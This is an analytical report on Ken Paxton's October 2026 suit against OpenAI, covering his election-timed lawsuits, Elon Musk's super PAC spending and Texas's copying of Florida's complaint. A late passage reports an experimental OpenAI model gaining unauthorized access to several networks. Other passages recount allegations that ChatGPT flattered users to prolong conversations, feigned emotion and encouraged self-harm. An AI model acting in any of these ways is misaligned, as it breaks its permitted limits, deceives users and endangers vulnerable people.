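Bloomberg Government reported that in the same week Paxton also sued a pediatrician and a hospital over transgender care for minors, an online store that sold chest binders to girls, and a utility district connected to an Islamic real estate development. The lawsuits have little in common legally, but all appeal to conservative Republican primary voters.

The table sets the technology suits from October 2024 to the runoff against the election calendar.

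| Date of suit | Companies sued | Election calendar |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | TikTok | Six months before Paxton entered the race |
| January 2025 | TikTok, second suit | Three months before he entered the race |
| Fall 2025 | Roblox | Months before the primary |
| December 15, 2025 | Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense, TCL | 78 days before the primary |
| February 11, 2026 | Snap | 20 days before the primary |
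| February 17–20, 2026 | TP-Link, Anzu Robotics, Lorex, Temu, Shein | 11 to 14 days before the primary, during early voting |
| May 11, 2026 | Netflix | 15 days before the runoff |
| May 21, 2026 | Meta and WhatsApp | 5 days before the runoff, during early voting |
| May 22, 2026 | Discord | 4 days before the runoff, last day of early voting |

Of the 15 companies Paxton sued during his campaign for the nomination, he sued nine in the three weeks before the primary or the three weeks before the runoff. Those six weeks made up about a tenth of the campaign. Over five years he had filed at least two dozen suits against large technology companies, an average of less than one every six weeks. Excluding the five companies with links to China, he sued four in these six weeks: Snap, Netflix, Meta and Discord.

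These numbers should be read with caution because the table is probably incomplete and reporters may pay more attention to a suit when an election is near. The five February suits over China were also a single effort, which the law firm King & Spalding called "a coordinated series" in *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations* (2026). If those suits count as one decision, and the December suits against television makers as another, Paxton acted seven times during the primary campaign. Five of those actions came within three weeks of a vote, which is still far more than an even spread would produce.

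Some of the timing may have other causes. In the weeks before Paxton sued TP-Link and Shein, Governor Greg Abbott added both to a list of products banned from state devices, which gave Paxton an official decision to cite. The New Mexico verdict against Meta in March could have encouraged attorneys general to file similar cases that spring. Neither event explains why Paxton filed so many cases in the weeks when Texans were voting.

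Paxton's suit against the messaging platform Discord is the best example of one with both a long history and convenient timing. He began investigating Discord in 2024. In October 2025 he expanded the inquiry after reports that the man accused of killing the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk had used the platform, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office. Nevada, Indiana and New Jersey sued Discord before he did. The Texas Tribune (2026) nevertheless described his suit as the latest in a "recent flurry" ahead of the runoff. Discord said that the suit misrepresented its platform and its investment in safety.

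The National Law Review's *Texas AG Secures Temporary Restraining Order Against Discord* (2026) reported that a Texas court issued the order on the day Paxton filed. The order suggests that the judge found the allegations serious and urgent, but it does not show that Paxton would win, because the court acted without first hearing Discord's side.

The other May suits accused companies of breaking promises about privacy. Paxton said Netflix had presented itself as careful with personal data while it tracked users, including children, and shared what it learned with data brokers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ken Paxton sues Netflix for ‘spying’ on users and tracking data* (2026). He also said WhatsApp could read messages it had promised to keep private. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, denied this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections*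 (2026). The February suit against Snap was more like the later one against OpenAI. It accused Snap of rating Snapchat as suitable for children aged 12 and over even though the app often showed them sexual content and drug use, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Paxton filed the TP-Link, Netflix and Discord cases in Collin County, which he once represented in the Texas Legislature. He also sued OpenAI there in October. He justified suing TP-Link in the county by noting that local Best Buy and Walmart stores sold its routers, which is true of many counties. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reviewed hundreds of cases that Cornyn and Abbott had filed outside the five large urban counties when they were attorney general, and found that each had a clear connection to the county where it was filed. Texas consumer protection law gives the attorney general more choice of county than most plaintiffs.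 Suing OpenAI in Collin County was therefore routine for Paxton and is not evidence of a link to Musk.

### Why the suits were good politics

In his victory speech on May 26, Paxton said that as attorney general he had sued some of the world's largest companies for exposing children to "dangerous, addictive material." He promised that in the Senate he would keep fighting to protect Texas children from large technology companies.

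Voters in both parties were likely to approve of Paxton's technology lawsuits. After the runoff, The Texas Tribune reported that recent polls showed opposition to new data centers among both Republicans and Democrats, a belief that social media companies have too much power, and broad distrust of technology executives. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told the Tribune that voters of both parties wanted stricter regulation, and that he heard the same complaints about technology "oligarchs" from Paxton and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont.

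Steinhauser thought the issue was both real and politically useful. He thought Paxton had taken it up partly because he and his staff had heard about the harm to children or seen it in their own families. "If the politics of this was bad, maybe they wouldn't do it," he added. This was Steinhauser's impression, and neither Paxton's campaign nor his office would comment. But his explanation fits the dates better than either motive would alone. Paxton began the privacy work and several of the investigations before he was a Senate candidate, which suggests that he cared about the subject or at least saw a strong legal case. Once he was running, he filed most of the suits when voters were about to decide.

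The suits may not have won Paxton many votes in the runoff. He received about as many as in March, while Cornyn's total fell by more than 400,000, according to Brookings. Paxton won mainly because Cornyn's supporters did not vote in the runoff. In November he would need people who did not vote in Republican primaries. Many of them were unlikely to care about Cornyn's old legal opinions, but a suit over children's safety could appeal to them too.

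## Musk's money in the Texas Senate race, July to October 2026

In September 2026 Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. The fund transferred the same amount to Texas PAC, a new group set up to elect Paxton. Musk gave another $10 million to an older pro-Paxton group. The public learned of most of this between October 12 and October 15, less than two weeks before Paxton sued OpenAI.

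### Paxton's position in late August

After the runoff, Paxton had little money to reach the wider electorate. By early September his campaign had spent about $264,000 on general election advertising, most of it online, while Talarico's had spent $40.1 million, according to The Texas Tribune. Talarico had raised $72 million for the whole election cycle and Paxton $16.8 million, according to *Elon Musk’s super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas* (Hammann, 2026). In late August Talarico began airing a television advertisement about the corruption allegations against Paxton.

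Public polls had Talarico slightly ahead. In August the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, moved the race to "toss up," according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Super PAC Drops $10 Million in Texas Senate Race* (2026). Private polls were apparently worse for Paxton. Isenstadt (2026) reports in *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* that polling seen by Musk's advisers and the Senate Leadership Fund suggested Paxton's chances were sinking while he was off television, but gives no numbers.

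In the spring of 2025 the fund told donors that electing Paxton could cost $150 million to $200 million, far more than electing Cornyn. Texas has 20 media markets, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune estimated that running a single television advertisement statewide cost $8 million a week. The fund had reserved advertising time in nearly every competitive Senate race except Texas. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said that Senate Republicans "don't have the money budgeted for Texas" and that he hoped President Trump would spend $100 million or $200 million there.

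Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., had more than $400 million. On September 4 it made its first purchase of the general election, $10 million in streaming and digital ads, with half the money promoting Paxton and half attacking Talarico. Paxton also had help from a super PAC that supports Senator Ted Cruz, from a group funded by the West Texas billionaire Tim Dunn, and from Preserve Texas Inc., which had backed him in the primary without naming its donors. His largest outside supporter was Lone Star Liberty PAC, which had spent $18.9 million on the general election by early September.

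That same week, Musk's own super PAC, America PAC, reported its first spending of the year, about $840,000 for printing (usually mailers and flyers) on behalf of 15 candidates. Almost $250,000 of this was for Paxton, more than for anyone else, and most of the Texas spending dated from August 20. The next night America PAC disclosed another $2.9 million, nearly half of it for Texas, according to Schouten and Svitek's *Musk has started spending money to help Ken Paxton*. The group was also hiring in Texas, and one person who had spoken to it expected a large operation to get voters to the polls.

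### The $20 million arrangement

Musk had committed far more than these disclosures showed. In late August his chief political adviser, Chris Young, called Alex Latcham, the president of the Senate Leadership Fund. Young offered $5 million from Musk to a super PAC backing Paxton if the group matched it with money from other donors. Latcham proposed instead that Musk give $10 million, the pro-Paxton group raise $5 million and the Senate Leadership Fund add $5 million. Young agreed, and within days Republicans had $20 million to put Paxton on television, according to Isenstadt.

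Musk gave $10 million to Lone Star Liberty PAC, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). *Elon Musk's $158M Donation Traced to GOP Group Backing Ken Paxton* (Singh, 2026), which summarizes the New York Times, reports that a $10 million gift from Musk helped a pro-Paxton super PAC start its television advertising in late August. That super PAC was probably Lone Star Liberty PAC.

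Musk's money quickly shifted the balance of spending in the race. In August, Democrats spent $13.3 million on advertising and Republicans spent $4.7 million. In the first week of September, outside groups led by Lone Star Liberty PAC spent a combined $11 million, while Talarico's campaign spent roughly $4 million.

The Texas Tribune reported in early September that the Senate Leadership Fund had put no money into the Texas general election, which seems to contradict the account of the $20 million. Both accounts could be right if the fund gave its $5 million to Lone Star Liberty PAC and bought no advertising in its own name. Such a gift would not have become public until one of the two groups next reported to the FEC.

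The law restricts outside groups' coordination with candidates, but it lets them bargain with one another in this way. Isenstadt does not report that Paxton or anyone from his campaign took part in the conversation. America PAC's spokesman, Andrew Romeo, told CNN that the group was working "in full coordination with the entire GOP apparatus," but that phrase is too vague to show that the group was in contact with Paxton's campaign.

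### $158 million through Texas PAC

Young and Latcham's organizations soon decided that $20 million was far too little for Texas. On September 9, the first day of a Republican convention in Dallas, Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund $75 million. The next day the fund transferred the same amount to Texas PAC. At a donor lunch during the convention, Thune said Republicans had to hold Texas to keep their Senate majority, and Latcham argued for a very large intervention.

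Musk gave the fund another $83 million on September 23, and the fund transferred $83 million to Texas PAC the next day. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) cites the groups' FEC filings for these dates and amounts. Texas PAC also reported receiving the full $158 million in those filings.

Isenstadt says the fund launched Texas PAC on September 11, the day after the convention, but ABC News says the PAC was a few weeks old when the first transfer arrived. The PAC must have existed by September 10 to receive the money, so it probably launched publicly on September 11.

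There is a very strong case for treating the money that Texas PAC received from the Senate Leadership Fund as Musk's, though the matching sums do not prove it. The fund had other donors, and, as Singh notes, the filings do not show that his particular dollars paid for the transfers. But Texas PAC would almost certainly not have received so much without him. Musk supplied nearly 58% of the $273 million that the fund raised from July through September, and the fund finished September with $155 million. If it had sent Texas PAC $158 million without his gifts and changed nothing else, it would have run out of money. It had also avoided spending on Texas advertising until Musk's adviser called.

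The sum was very large compared with what the candidates were raising. From July through September, Paxton's campaign raised $18 million and Talarico's raised $64 million, a record for a Senate race. By mid-October, Texas PAC had reported spending more than $100 million to promote Paxton and attack Talarico. According to Isenstadt, the arrangement also let the fund use other money to defend Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, where the races were unexpectedly close.

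Musk funded groups that supported Paxton, not Paxton's campaign. His $158 million went to the Senate Leadership Fund, and an equal sum went on to Texas PAC. Neither super PAC could lawfully pass the money on to Paxton's campaign, and it bought less advertising than it would have if his campaign had spent it, because broadcasters must charge candidates a lower rate than they charge outside groups. Some coverage implied that Paxton himself had received the money. Ray's *Elon Musk Pumps Over $150 Million Into Senate GOP Group* (2026), for instance, reported in its subheading that a super PAC had spent the same sum "on Paxton's Senate campaign."

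The distinction matters for campaign finance law but much less for Paxton's possible motives. He was in danger of losing the race, and he had been nearly absent from television until Musk's money changed that.

### What the totals count

News reports gave different totals for Musk's spending, mostly because some counted only money for Paxton, others counted money for all Republicans, and their counts ended on different dates.

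The New York Times's figure of $276 million covers Musk's gifts to Republican groups across the country from July through September. The Associated Press and ABC News listed its parts: the $158 million for the Senate Leadership Fund, the $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC, about $76 million for America PAC, $20 million for the main super PAC for House Republicans, $2 million for the Republican Attorneys General Association and $10 million for the equivalent group for governors.

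The $158 million and the $10 million total $168 million, about 61% of what Musk gave in those three months. This is the best-documented figure for his support of Paxton, but it is a minimum because America PAC was also spending on the race.

The Tribune's "nearly $200 million" probably includes part of that spending. Van Brugen (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, wrote in *Musk's Mind-Blowing Cash Splurge to Rescue Trump Revealed* that America PAC had spent $71 million on Republican candidates by October 22, with "a hefty portion" going to the Texas race. The Tribune's figure is right if about $30 million of that was for Paxton, which is plausible because Texas took between a third and a half of America PAC's earliest spending. After the election, The New Indian Express' *'Feel pretty foolish'* (2026) gave a higher estimate of $220 million for Paxton, which would mean America PAC spent about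 $52 million on him.

Musk's totals for the whole election cycle are larger because he started giving again in December 2025. *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (De Guzman, 2026) put his spending at roughly $366 million by October 13, including the $276 million since July. He gave America PAC another $77 million in the first two weeks of October. FEC data available on October 29 showed at least $445.77 million in all, according to *Elon Musk contributes at least $445.77 mn to Republican-aligned groups* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

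The committees' reports after the election added $40.9 million, but news organizations still disagreed about the final sum. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's total of $486 million, while *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) cites CNBC's total of $515 million. Bloomberg's total fits the earlier filings better, since adding the $40.9 million to the October figure gives $486.7 million. America PAC also returned $20 million to Musk after the election, but that refund is too small to explain the difference of about $29 million between the two totals.

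| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $158 million | Two September gifts to the Senate Leadership Fund, which sent equal sums to Texas PAC | ABC News |
| $168 million | The same, plus $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC | Sum of reported gifts |
| Nearly $200 million | Support for Paxton, probably including some of America PAC's spending | The Texas Tribune, in its story on the suit |
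| $220 million | A later estimate of support for Paxton | The New Indian Express |
| $276 million | Gifts to Republican groups nationwide, July through September | Associated Press, after the New York Times |
| $486 million or $515 million | Gifts nationwide over the whole election cycle | Political Wire, after Bloomberg; Porter, after CNBC |

The final national totals do not show how much of the money helped Paxton. The most reliable figure for him is still $168 million, and the Tribune's "nearly $200 million" is a reasonable estimate.

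### Why Musk spent it

Musk's representatives said he was trying to keep Republicans in power. Romeo told CNN in early September that America PAC's "only priority" was to keep Republicans in full control of Washington and stop the left. In October, he told the New York Times that if Democrats won, the country risked becoming "socialist, woke and borderless."

Much of the spending fits this explanation. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take the Senate, and Thune said of Texas that Republicans "flat have to win there." Musk also paid for work in Senate races in Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine and in more than 30 House districts. Texas received by far the largest share, but it was an unusually expensive state, and Paxton was a weak fundraiser. The $168 million for Paxton falls within the $150 million to $200 million that the Senate Leadership Fund had predicted in 2025, before anyone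 knew who would pay. The cost of winning Texas is therefore enough to explain the size of Musk's gifts.

Musk described his aim differently after the election. At a New York Times conference on November 18, he said he had wanted "either the presidency, the House or the Senate" to belong to the other party, and that he had failed. His meaning is unclear, because Democrats had won both chambers while Trump remained president, which on one reading is what he wanted. Perhaps he meant that he had hoped Republicans would keep at least one chamber. He also said that divided government might be best for the country, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Feels Foolish for Midterms Spending* (2026). These remarks don't match Romeo's "full control of Washington." Romeo's statement is probably the better guide to the spending, because he made it while the money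 was being spent and before Musk had a defeat to explain.

Others saw business reasons. Musk has moved the headquarters of several companies to Texas, and Tesla and SpaceX are working together on a large chip factory outside Houston. Matt Langston, a Texas Republican strategist not involved with America PAC, told CNN that Musk's operation "does not need to have a Democrat in their backyard." Musk had also given $3 million to Texans for Lawsuit Reform, which campaigns for limits on civil suits, and $2 million to a group that helps elect Republican judges. These gifts suggest he cared about how Texas courts treat companies.

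Van Brugen pointed to federal politics. Democrats were promising to investigate Musk's businesses and his work cutting the federal government under Trump, and a planned merger of Tesla and SpaceX would attract regulators' attention. On October 21 Musk responded to a report about the Democrats' plans by writing on X, "Live by the sword, die by the sword." Van Brugen's explanation of Musk's motives is an inference, but a reasonable one, since a Republican Senate would have protected him from some of these investigations whether or not the senator from Texas was Paxton.

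The accounts of the gifts by Isenstadt, the Associated Press, ABC News, and Schouten and Svitek do not mention OpenAI, xAI or AI regulation. All of them predate the suit, so the reporters had little reason to ask about OpenAI, and Musk's spokesman would have been unlikely to volunteer a private grievance. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Musk never thought about OpenAI. Still, the evidence linking the donations to the company is circumstantial, and nobody involved in the spending had publicly described a link.

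Schouten and Svitek found Musk's dealings with Paxton's office mixed. They reported Paxton's investigation of the advertising boycott that Musk had complained about, but also that Musk's allies had fought Paxton in court over his orders to release certain records about Starbase, the Texas town where SpaceX is based. The records dispute was minor, but it shows that the office did not always take Musk's side.

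The timing also makes a simple exchange of money for a lawsuit less likely. Musk had made his large gifts to the Senate Leadership Fund by September 23, a month before the suit, and Paxton was leaving the attorney general's office in January whether he won or lost. If Musk wanted influence over AI policy, Paxton's Senate vote would have been useful for at least six years. Still, Paxton knew who his supporters were, and he could have sued a company that Musk disliked without anyone asking him to.

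### When the public learned of the gifts

For about five weeks, the public did not know who had funded Texas PAC, and Texans who saw its first advertisements could not find out that Musk was probably paying for them. In early September, reporters could see the few million dollars that America PAC had spent, and Democrats were already using Musk's name against Republicans who benefited from that spending. The much larger gifts would appear only in the reports that the groups had to file with the FEC by mid-October.

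The New York Times published the $276 million and $158 million figures on October 12, a few days before the filing deadline. Musk's representatives had supplied them, according to Raw Story's *Ken Paxton gets an Elon Musk-sized life raft* (2026). His team lost little by releasing the numbers early, since the filings were about to reveal the same gifts, and it could add its own explanation. The Associated Press reported the figures the same day and called the Texas race a major focus of Musk's efforts, but the only gift it tied directly to Paxton was the $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC.

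The route Musk's money took to Texas PAC became public on October 15. That morning, Isenstadt described the negotiations and the two September gifts. After the filings came out, CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group* reported at 9:22 p.m. Eastern time that Musk's donation had helped Paxton. Other national outlets followed the next day. On October 17, Salon republished the Texas Tribune's story, by Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), as *Elon Musk is the donor behind Senate Republicans’ massive rescue mission*.

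When Paxton sued OpenAI, anyone following the race could therefore have known for at least eight days that Musk was his largest backer. Paxton may have known sooner, since the fund had been asking donors to help him since September. Reporters covering the suit had already been writing about the connection all week. Early on October 23, the day Paxton filed, van Brugen reported that Musk's spending on the midterms had passed $445 million.

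## The lawsuit of October 23, 2026 and the Florida complaint before it

Paxton filed the suit on Friday, October 23, 2026, in a state district court in Collin County. Much of its wording came from a complaint that Florida had filed against OpenAI and Altman on June 1, almost three months before Musk's first known gift to help Paxton. Ashley Keller, a private lawyer, represents both states. Texas dropped most of Florida's legal claims but added two demands that would restrict OpenAI far more: a ban on minors using ChatGPT and outside approval of every new AI model.

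### What Texas alleged

Texas sued several OpenAI companies and Altman personally on two legal claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Under the DTPA, Texas claims that the defendants deceived the public about ChatGPT. The state says they failed to warn of its dangers, presented it as safe when it encourages self-harm, and presented it as reliable when it is not. They also allegedly let it present itself as having human emotions so that users would trust and keep talking to it.

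Under the SCOPE Act, Texas claims that the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages at all, and that the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it. It also accuses OpenAI of not verifying that people who claim to be a child's parent are telling the truth, and of not giving verified parents the tools the act requires, such as a way to limit the sale of their child's personal information.

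If the SCOPE Act covers chatbots, the claim about parents looks stronger than the one about age. The act requires a service to have users register their age, and Texas concedes that the paid version asks for it. Paxton seems to read the act as requiring proof of age. In May he asked a court to make Discord verify every user's age under the same law, The Texas Tribune reported.

Texas cites several deaths to support its claims. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine the supplement kratom with Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Phoenix Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT questions before killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Jesse Van Rootselaar had long conversations with ChatGPT before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Texas drew at least part of this from news reports and other people's lawsuits, and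 no court has yet tested it.

### What Texas asked the court to order

Texas wants attorneys' fees, disgorgement of the defendants' gains, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation. It puts the total at more than $1 million, a minimum that 100 violations at the maximum penalty would reach.

The requested injunction could matter more to OpenAI than the money. It would bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas and from releasing any new model to Texas users until an independent evaluator had reviewed the model's safeguards and approved it. News stories called this evaluator "court-appointed," but the petition's phrase is "approved by the Court," which could let Texas or OpenAI propose someone for the judge to accept. Texas asked for both temporary and permanent injunctions, so these limits could start before a trial.

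The ban on minors goes further than the SCOPE Act, which gives parents some control over how their children use online services. Paxton had asked for less in the Discord case, where he wanted age checks. To get a ban, Texas would probably have to persuade the judge that clearer warnings and better parental controls could not protect children.

Texas also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and committing violence, according to Smalley. The request resembles the SCOPE Act's filtering requirement, which the courts had blocked under Section 230. Texas could answer that ChatGPT, unlike a social network, writes its own replies.

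### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026. He said the company's activities had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Florida prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

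Uthmeier sued on June 1. No state had sued OpenAI and Altman before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's Office's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's advertising, such as the claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default," with cases in which people died or became delusional after long conversations with the chatbot. The office argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and prolong conversations because longer conversations gave the company more training data and sold more subscriptions.

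Florida sued Altman personally because he allegedly made some of the dangerous decisions himself. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before that release. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then spent one week on safety testing that should have taken months, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. Florida says Nelson and Van Rootselaar both used GPT-4o.

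Florida's complaint cites news articles, published studies, OpenAI's posts and other people's lawsuits in its footnotes. Some of the evidence had become public through Musk's case against OpenAI. The complaint cites trial coverage of Greg Brockman's diary, in which he wrote about becoming a billionaire, and of a former board member's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" at the company. It also quotes Musk telling Altman either to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to do something on his own.

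Musk therefore contributed to Florida's case indirectly, since some of this evidence might have stayed private without his suit. Florida also sued only two weeks after he lost. But anyone could use evidence from a public trial, and Uthmeier announced his investigation 18 days before the trial opened. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Musk asked Florida to sue.

Many of the studies that Florida cites examined AI chatbots in general. Texas reuses one of them, a survey by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Such findings would support a case against Grok about as well as one against ChatGPT, so they do not explain why Paxton chose OpenAI. The deaths explain it better, because the victims or their killers had been using ChatGPT.

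### What Texas copied

The table compares Florida's complaint with the Texas petition and with the press release that Paxton's office issued on the day of the filing.

| Florida, June 1 | Texas, October 23 |
|---|---|
| "the exploitation of users (including Floridians)" | "the exploitation of users (including Texans)" |
| "at unacceptable costs" | "at unacceptable costs and jeopardizing everyone in Texas" |
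| "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" | "misrepresentations about their artificial intelligence products" |
| A "litany of harms" that comes from an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" | The same phrases, in the press release |
| "a tool that feigns human compassion" | The same words in the petition; "fakes human compassion" in the press release |
| "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" | The same words |
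| "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" | The same words |
| OpenAI's value rose from about $17 billion to over $850 billion | It rose from about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion |

The two sentences that Klibanoff quoted from the press release, on mass shooters, suicides and the AI arms race, are Florida's with a few words changed. Texas also opens its complaint with Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but would produce great companies. It took the remark from Florida's complaint, where it first appears in paragraph 157.

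Even the Texan victim came from Florida, whose complaint had already described Nelson's death. Ikner and Van Rootselaar are in it too.

Someone revised the text after June. The valuation is new, and "artificial intelligence products" has replaced "ChatGPT," a change that fits Texas's new demand for control over all of OpenAI's models.

Texas copied at least one exaggeration from Florida's complaint, the claim that ChatGPT collects children's data "with no parental oversight." Later in its complaint, Florida acknowledges that OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and that it alerts parents in some situations if they have linked their account to their child's. Florida's real objection, which is reasonable but much narrower, is that linking is optional and that parents cannot see what a child has told ChatGPT.

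The copying may also have created a legal problem. Florida's consumer protection law bans unfair and unconscionable practices as well as deceptive ones. Florida's lawyers wrote the list of wrongs to support their claims of unfairness and unconscionability, and Texas reused it. The list includes offering children unsuitable content without adequate age checks. That may well be unfair, but the DTPA's general ban covers only "false, misleading, or deceptive" conduct, and OpenAI could argue that a missing age check is not deceptive. Texas has a better case where it accuses OpenAI of describing ChatGPT falsely.

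### What Texas dropped and added

The two states' legal claims and demands differ much more than their descriptions of the facts.

| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Altman | Several OpenAI entities and Altman |
| Legal claims | Ten: four under its consumer protection law, plus negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance | Two: the DTPA and the SCOPE Act |
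| Civil penalties | Up to $10,000 per willful violation | Up to $10,000 per DTPA violation |
| Other money | Damages, including punitive damages; disgorgement; restitution | Disgorgement |
| Minors | No collection of data from children under 13 without notice to parents and their consent | No access to ChatGPT |
| New models | No demand | An independent evaluator must approve each one before its release in Texas |

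By dropping the negligence and product liability claims, Texas avoided having to prove that OpenAI's carelessness or ChatGPT's design caused anyone's death.

The rest was a typical Paxton case. Bloomberg's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* reported that he had sued Snap in the same county under the same two laws in February. The OpenAI petition largely combines Florida's account of the facts with legal claims that Paxton was already using against other companies.

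Paxton's decision to sue Altman personally is weak evidence of Musk's influence, even though Musk had been fighting Altman for years. Smalley called the move unusual, but Florida had already named Altman in June, and British Columbia also sued him along with OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian province had no obvious reason to help Musk.

If Musk did influence the Texas suit, his influence would most likely show in the two new demands. Both could help OpenAI's competitors, and Florida had built a large case without either. But Paxton could plausibly have had other reasons for them. A ban on minors was a simple promise for a candidate who had made children's safety part of his campaign. He may also have asked for more than he expected to get, as plaintiffs often do before negotiating a settlement.

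Texas may have asked for an evaluator because of an incident in July, after Florida had sued. An experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), and Hugging Face, another AI company, was among the victims. In August a group of states that included Alabama wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency, and on August 24 Alabama announced a subpoena. The incident gave attorneys general a new reason to want someone outside OpenAI to check its models. Coverage of the Texas suit does not link it to the incident, so the connection is only a possibility, but it would explain why Texas asked for an evaluator in October when Florida had not in June.

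### Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee

Keller, of the law firm Keller Postman, is on the signature page of Florida's complaint along with two colleagues and several of the state's own lawyers. Klibanoff calls Keller a "frequent flyer" in Paxton's cases, so Keller and Paxton had worked together before. Florida's complaint more likely reached Texas through Keller, though Texas could have copied it from the internet.

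Buzbee does not appear on Florida's complaint. Paxton chose Buzbee, his own impeachment lawyer, to represent Texas. That choice invites questions about favoritism toward Buzbee, but such favoritism would have nothing to do with Musk.

News coverage of the suit does not give the two lawyers' fee terms. States often pay private lawyers a share of what they recover, and even one percent of Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas would be $14 million. If Keller's firm has such an arrangement, it would profit from bringing the same case for as many states as possible. That ordinary commercial motive could explain how Florida's case reached Texas without Musk's involvement.

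### Why October?

Paxton's lawsuit resembles Florida's complaint, and Florida had made the main accusations by June 1, before Musk was a known major donor to Paxton. The resemblance is strong evidence that Paxton did not invent a case against OpenAI to please Musk.

But Florida's complaint does not explain why Paxton sued when he did. If anything, it makes the date look more like a choice. Florida sued 53 days after announcing an investigation. If Texas had started work the day Florida sued and taken just as long, it would have been ready in late July. Instead it sued 144 days after Florida, during early voting and eleven days before the election.

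Paxton's office may have spent some of that time investigating OpenAI, since it can demand documents without announcing it, but news coverage of the suit mentions no earlier Texas investigation of the company. Bloomberg did report an investigation before the Snap suit. The office had been interested in chatbots and children since at least December 2024, when it announced its investigation of Character.AI. But Paxton did not need a long investigation, because Florida had built its case from published material that Texas could reuse without getting documents from OpenAI.

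Other states also waited until October. On October 14, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot coached children to harm themselves, Bot Mutiny reported. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI about safety incidents. If Paxton's office gave OpenAI the usual seven days' notice, it contacted the company no more than two days after those suits. Paxton may have filed when he did partly to avoid falling behind the other states.

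The other states' suits would be hard to attribute to Musk. His gift to the Republican Attorneys General Association came after Florida sued. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, is a Democrat who had also opened an investigation of Grok. Paxton, by contrast, had taken public action only against Musk's competitor.

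## What news outlets said about the suit's motives

The Texas Tribune mentioned Musk directly below its headline, while the Washington Examiner emphasized the Senate election. Law360, two Fox television stations and the Dallas radio station WBAP presented the suit as a consumer protection case. Even the Tribune did not report that Musk had asked for the suit.

### Two versions of the Texas Tribune's story

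The first version of Klibanoff's article appeared at 2:44 p.m. on the day Paxton filed. The headline was neutral, but the subheading called Altman and ChatGPT top competitors to Musk, "the tech billionaire fueling Paxton's U.S. Senate campaign." Both claims are correct, but people who read only the headline and subheading would have learned who might benefit from the suit but not what OpenAI had allegedly done.

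Musk first appears in the seventh paragraph of the article's body, after the allegations, the injunction Paxton wanted and his earlier cases against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox. Klibanoff then contrasted Texas, which had taken no action against Musk over Grok, with California, which was investigating. She didn't say why Texas hadn't acted, but many readers would have guessed at a reason after seeing a subheading about Musk's support for Paxton.

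The later version, which The Gilmer Mirror reprinted on October 24, has more about Musk. Klibanoff now called him the "largest single donor" behind Paxton's campaign and put the sum at nearly $200 million. She also replaced the sentence about competition, which had suggested a business motive, with a short history in which Musk helped found OpenAI, left after a bitter conflict with Altman, started xAI and sued. That history also suggested a personal grudge.

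Klibanoff also wrote that the dismissal of Musk's lawsuit had cleared the way for ChatGPT to dominate the market. This is misleading, because ChatGPT was already the best-known chatbot when Musk sued in 2024. The claim also makes the Texas suit look like Musk's next attempt to stop OpenAI, which nothing in the article supports.

Both versions leave out Florida's complaint and the eight states that had sued OpenAI nine days before Texas. Both also quote phrases from Paxton's press release that match phrases in Florida's suit, which The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids* had quoted in June. Klibanoff may not have noticed the copying on the afternoon of the filing, but mentioning Florida would have let her readers know that another state had made much the same accusations before Musk was a known donor to Paxton's side.

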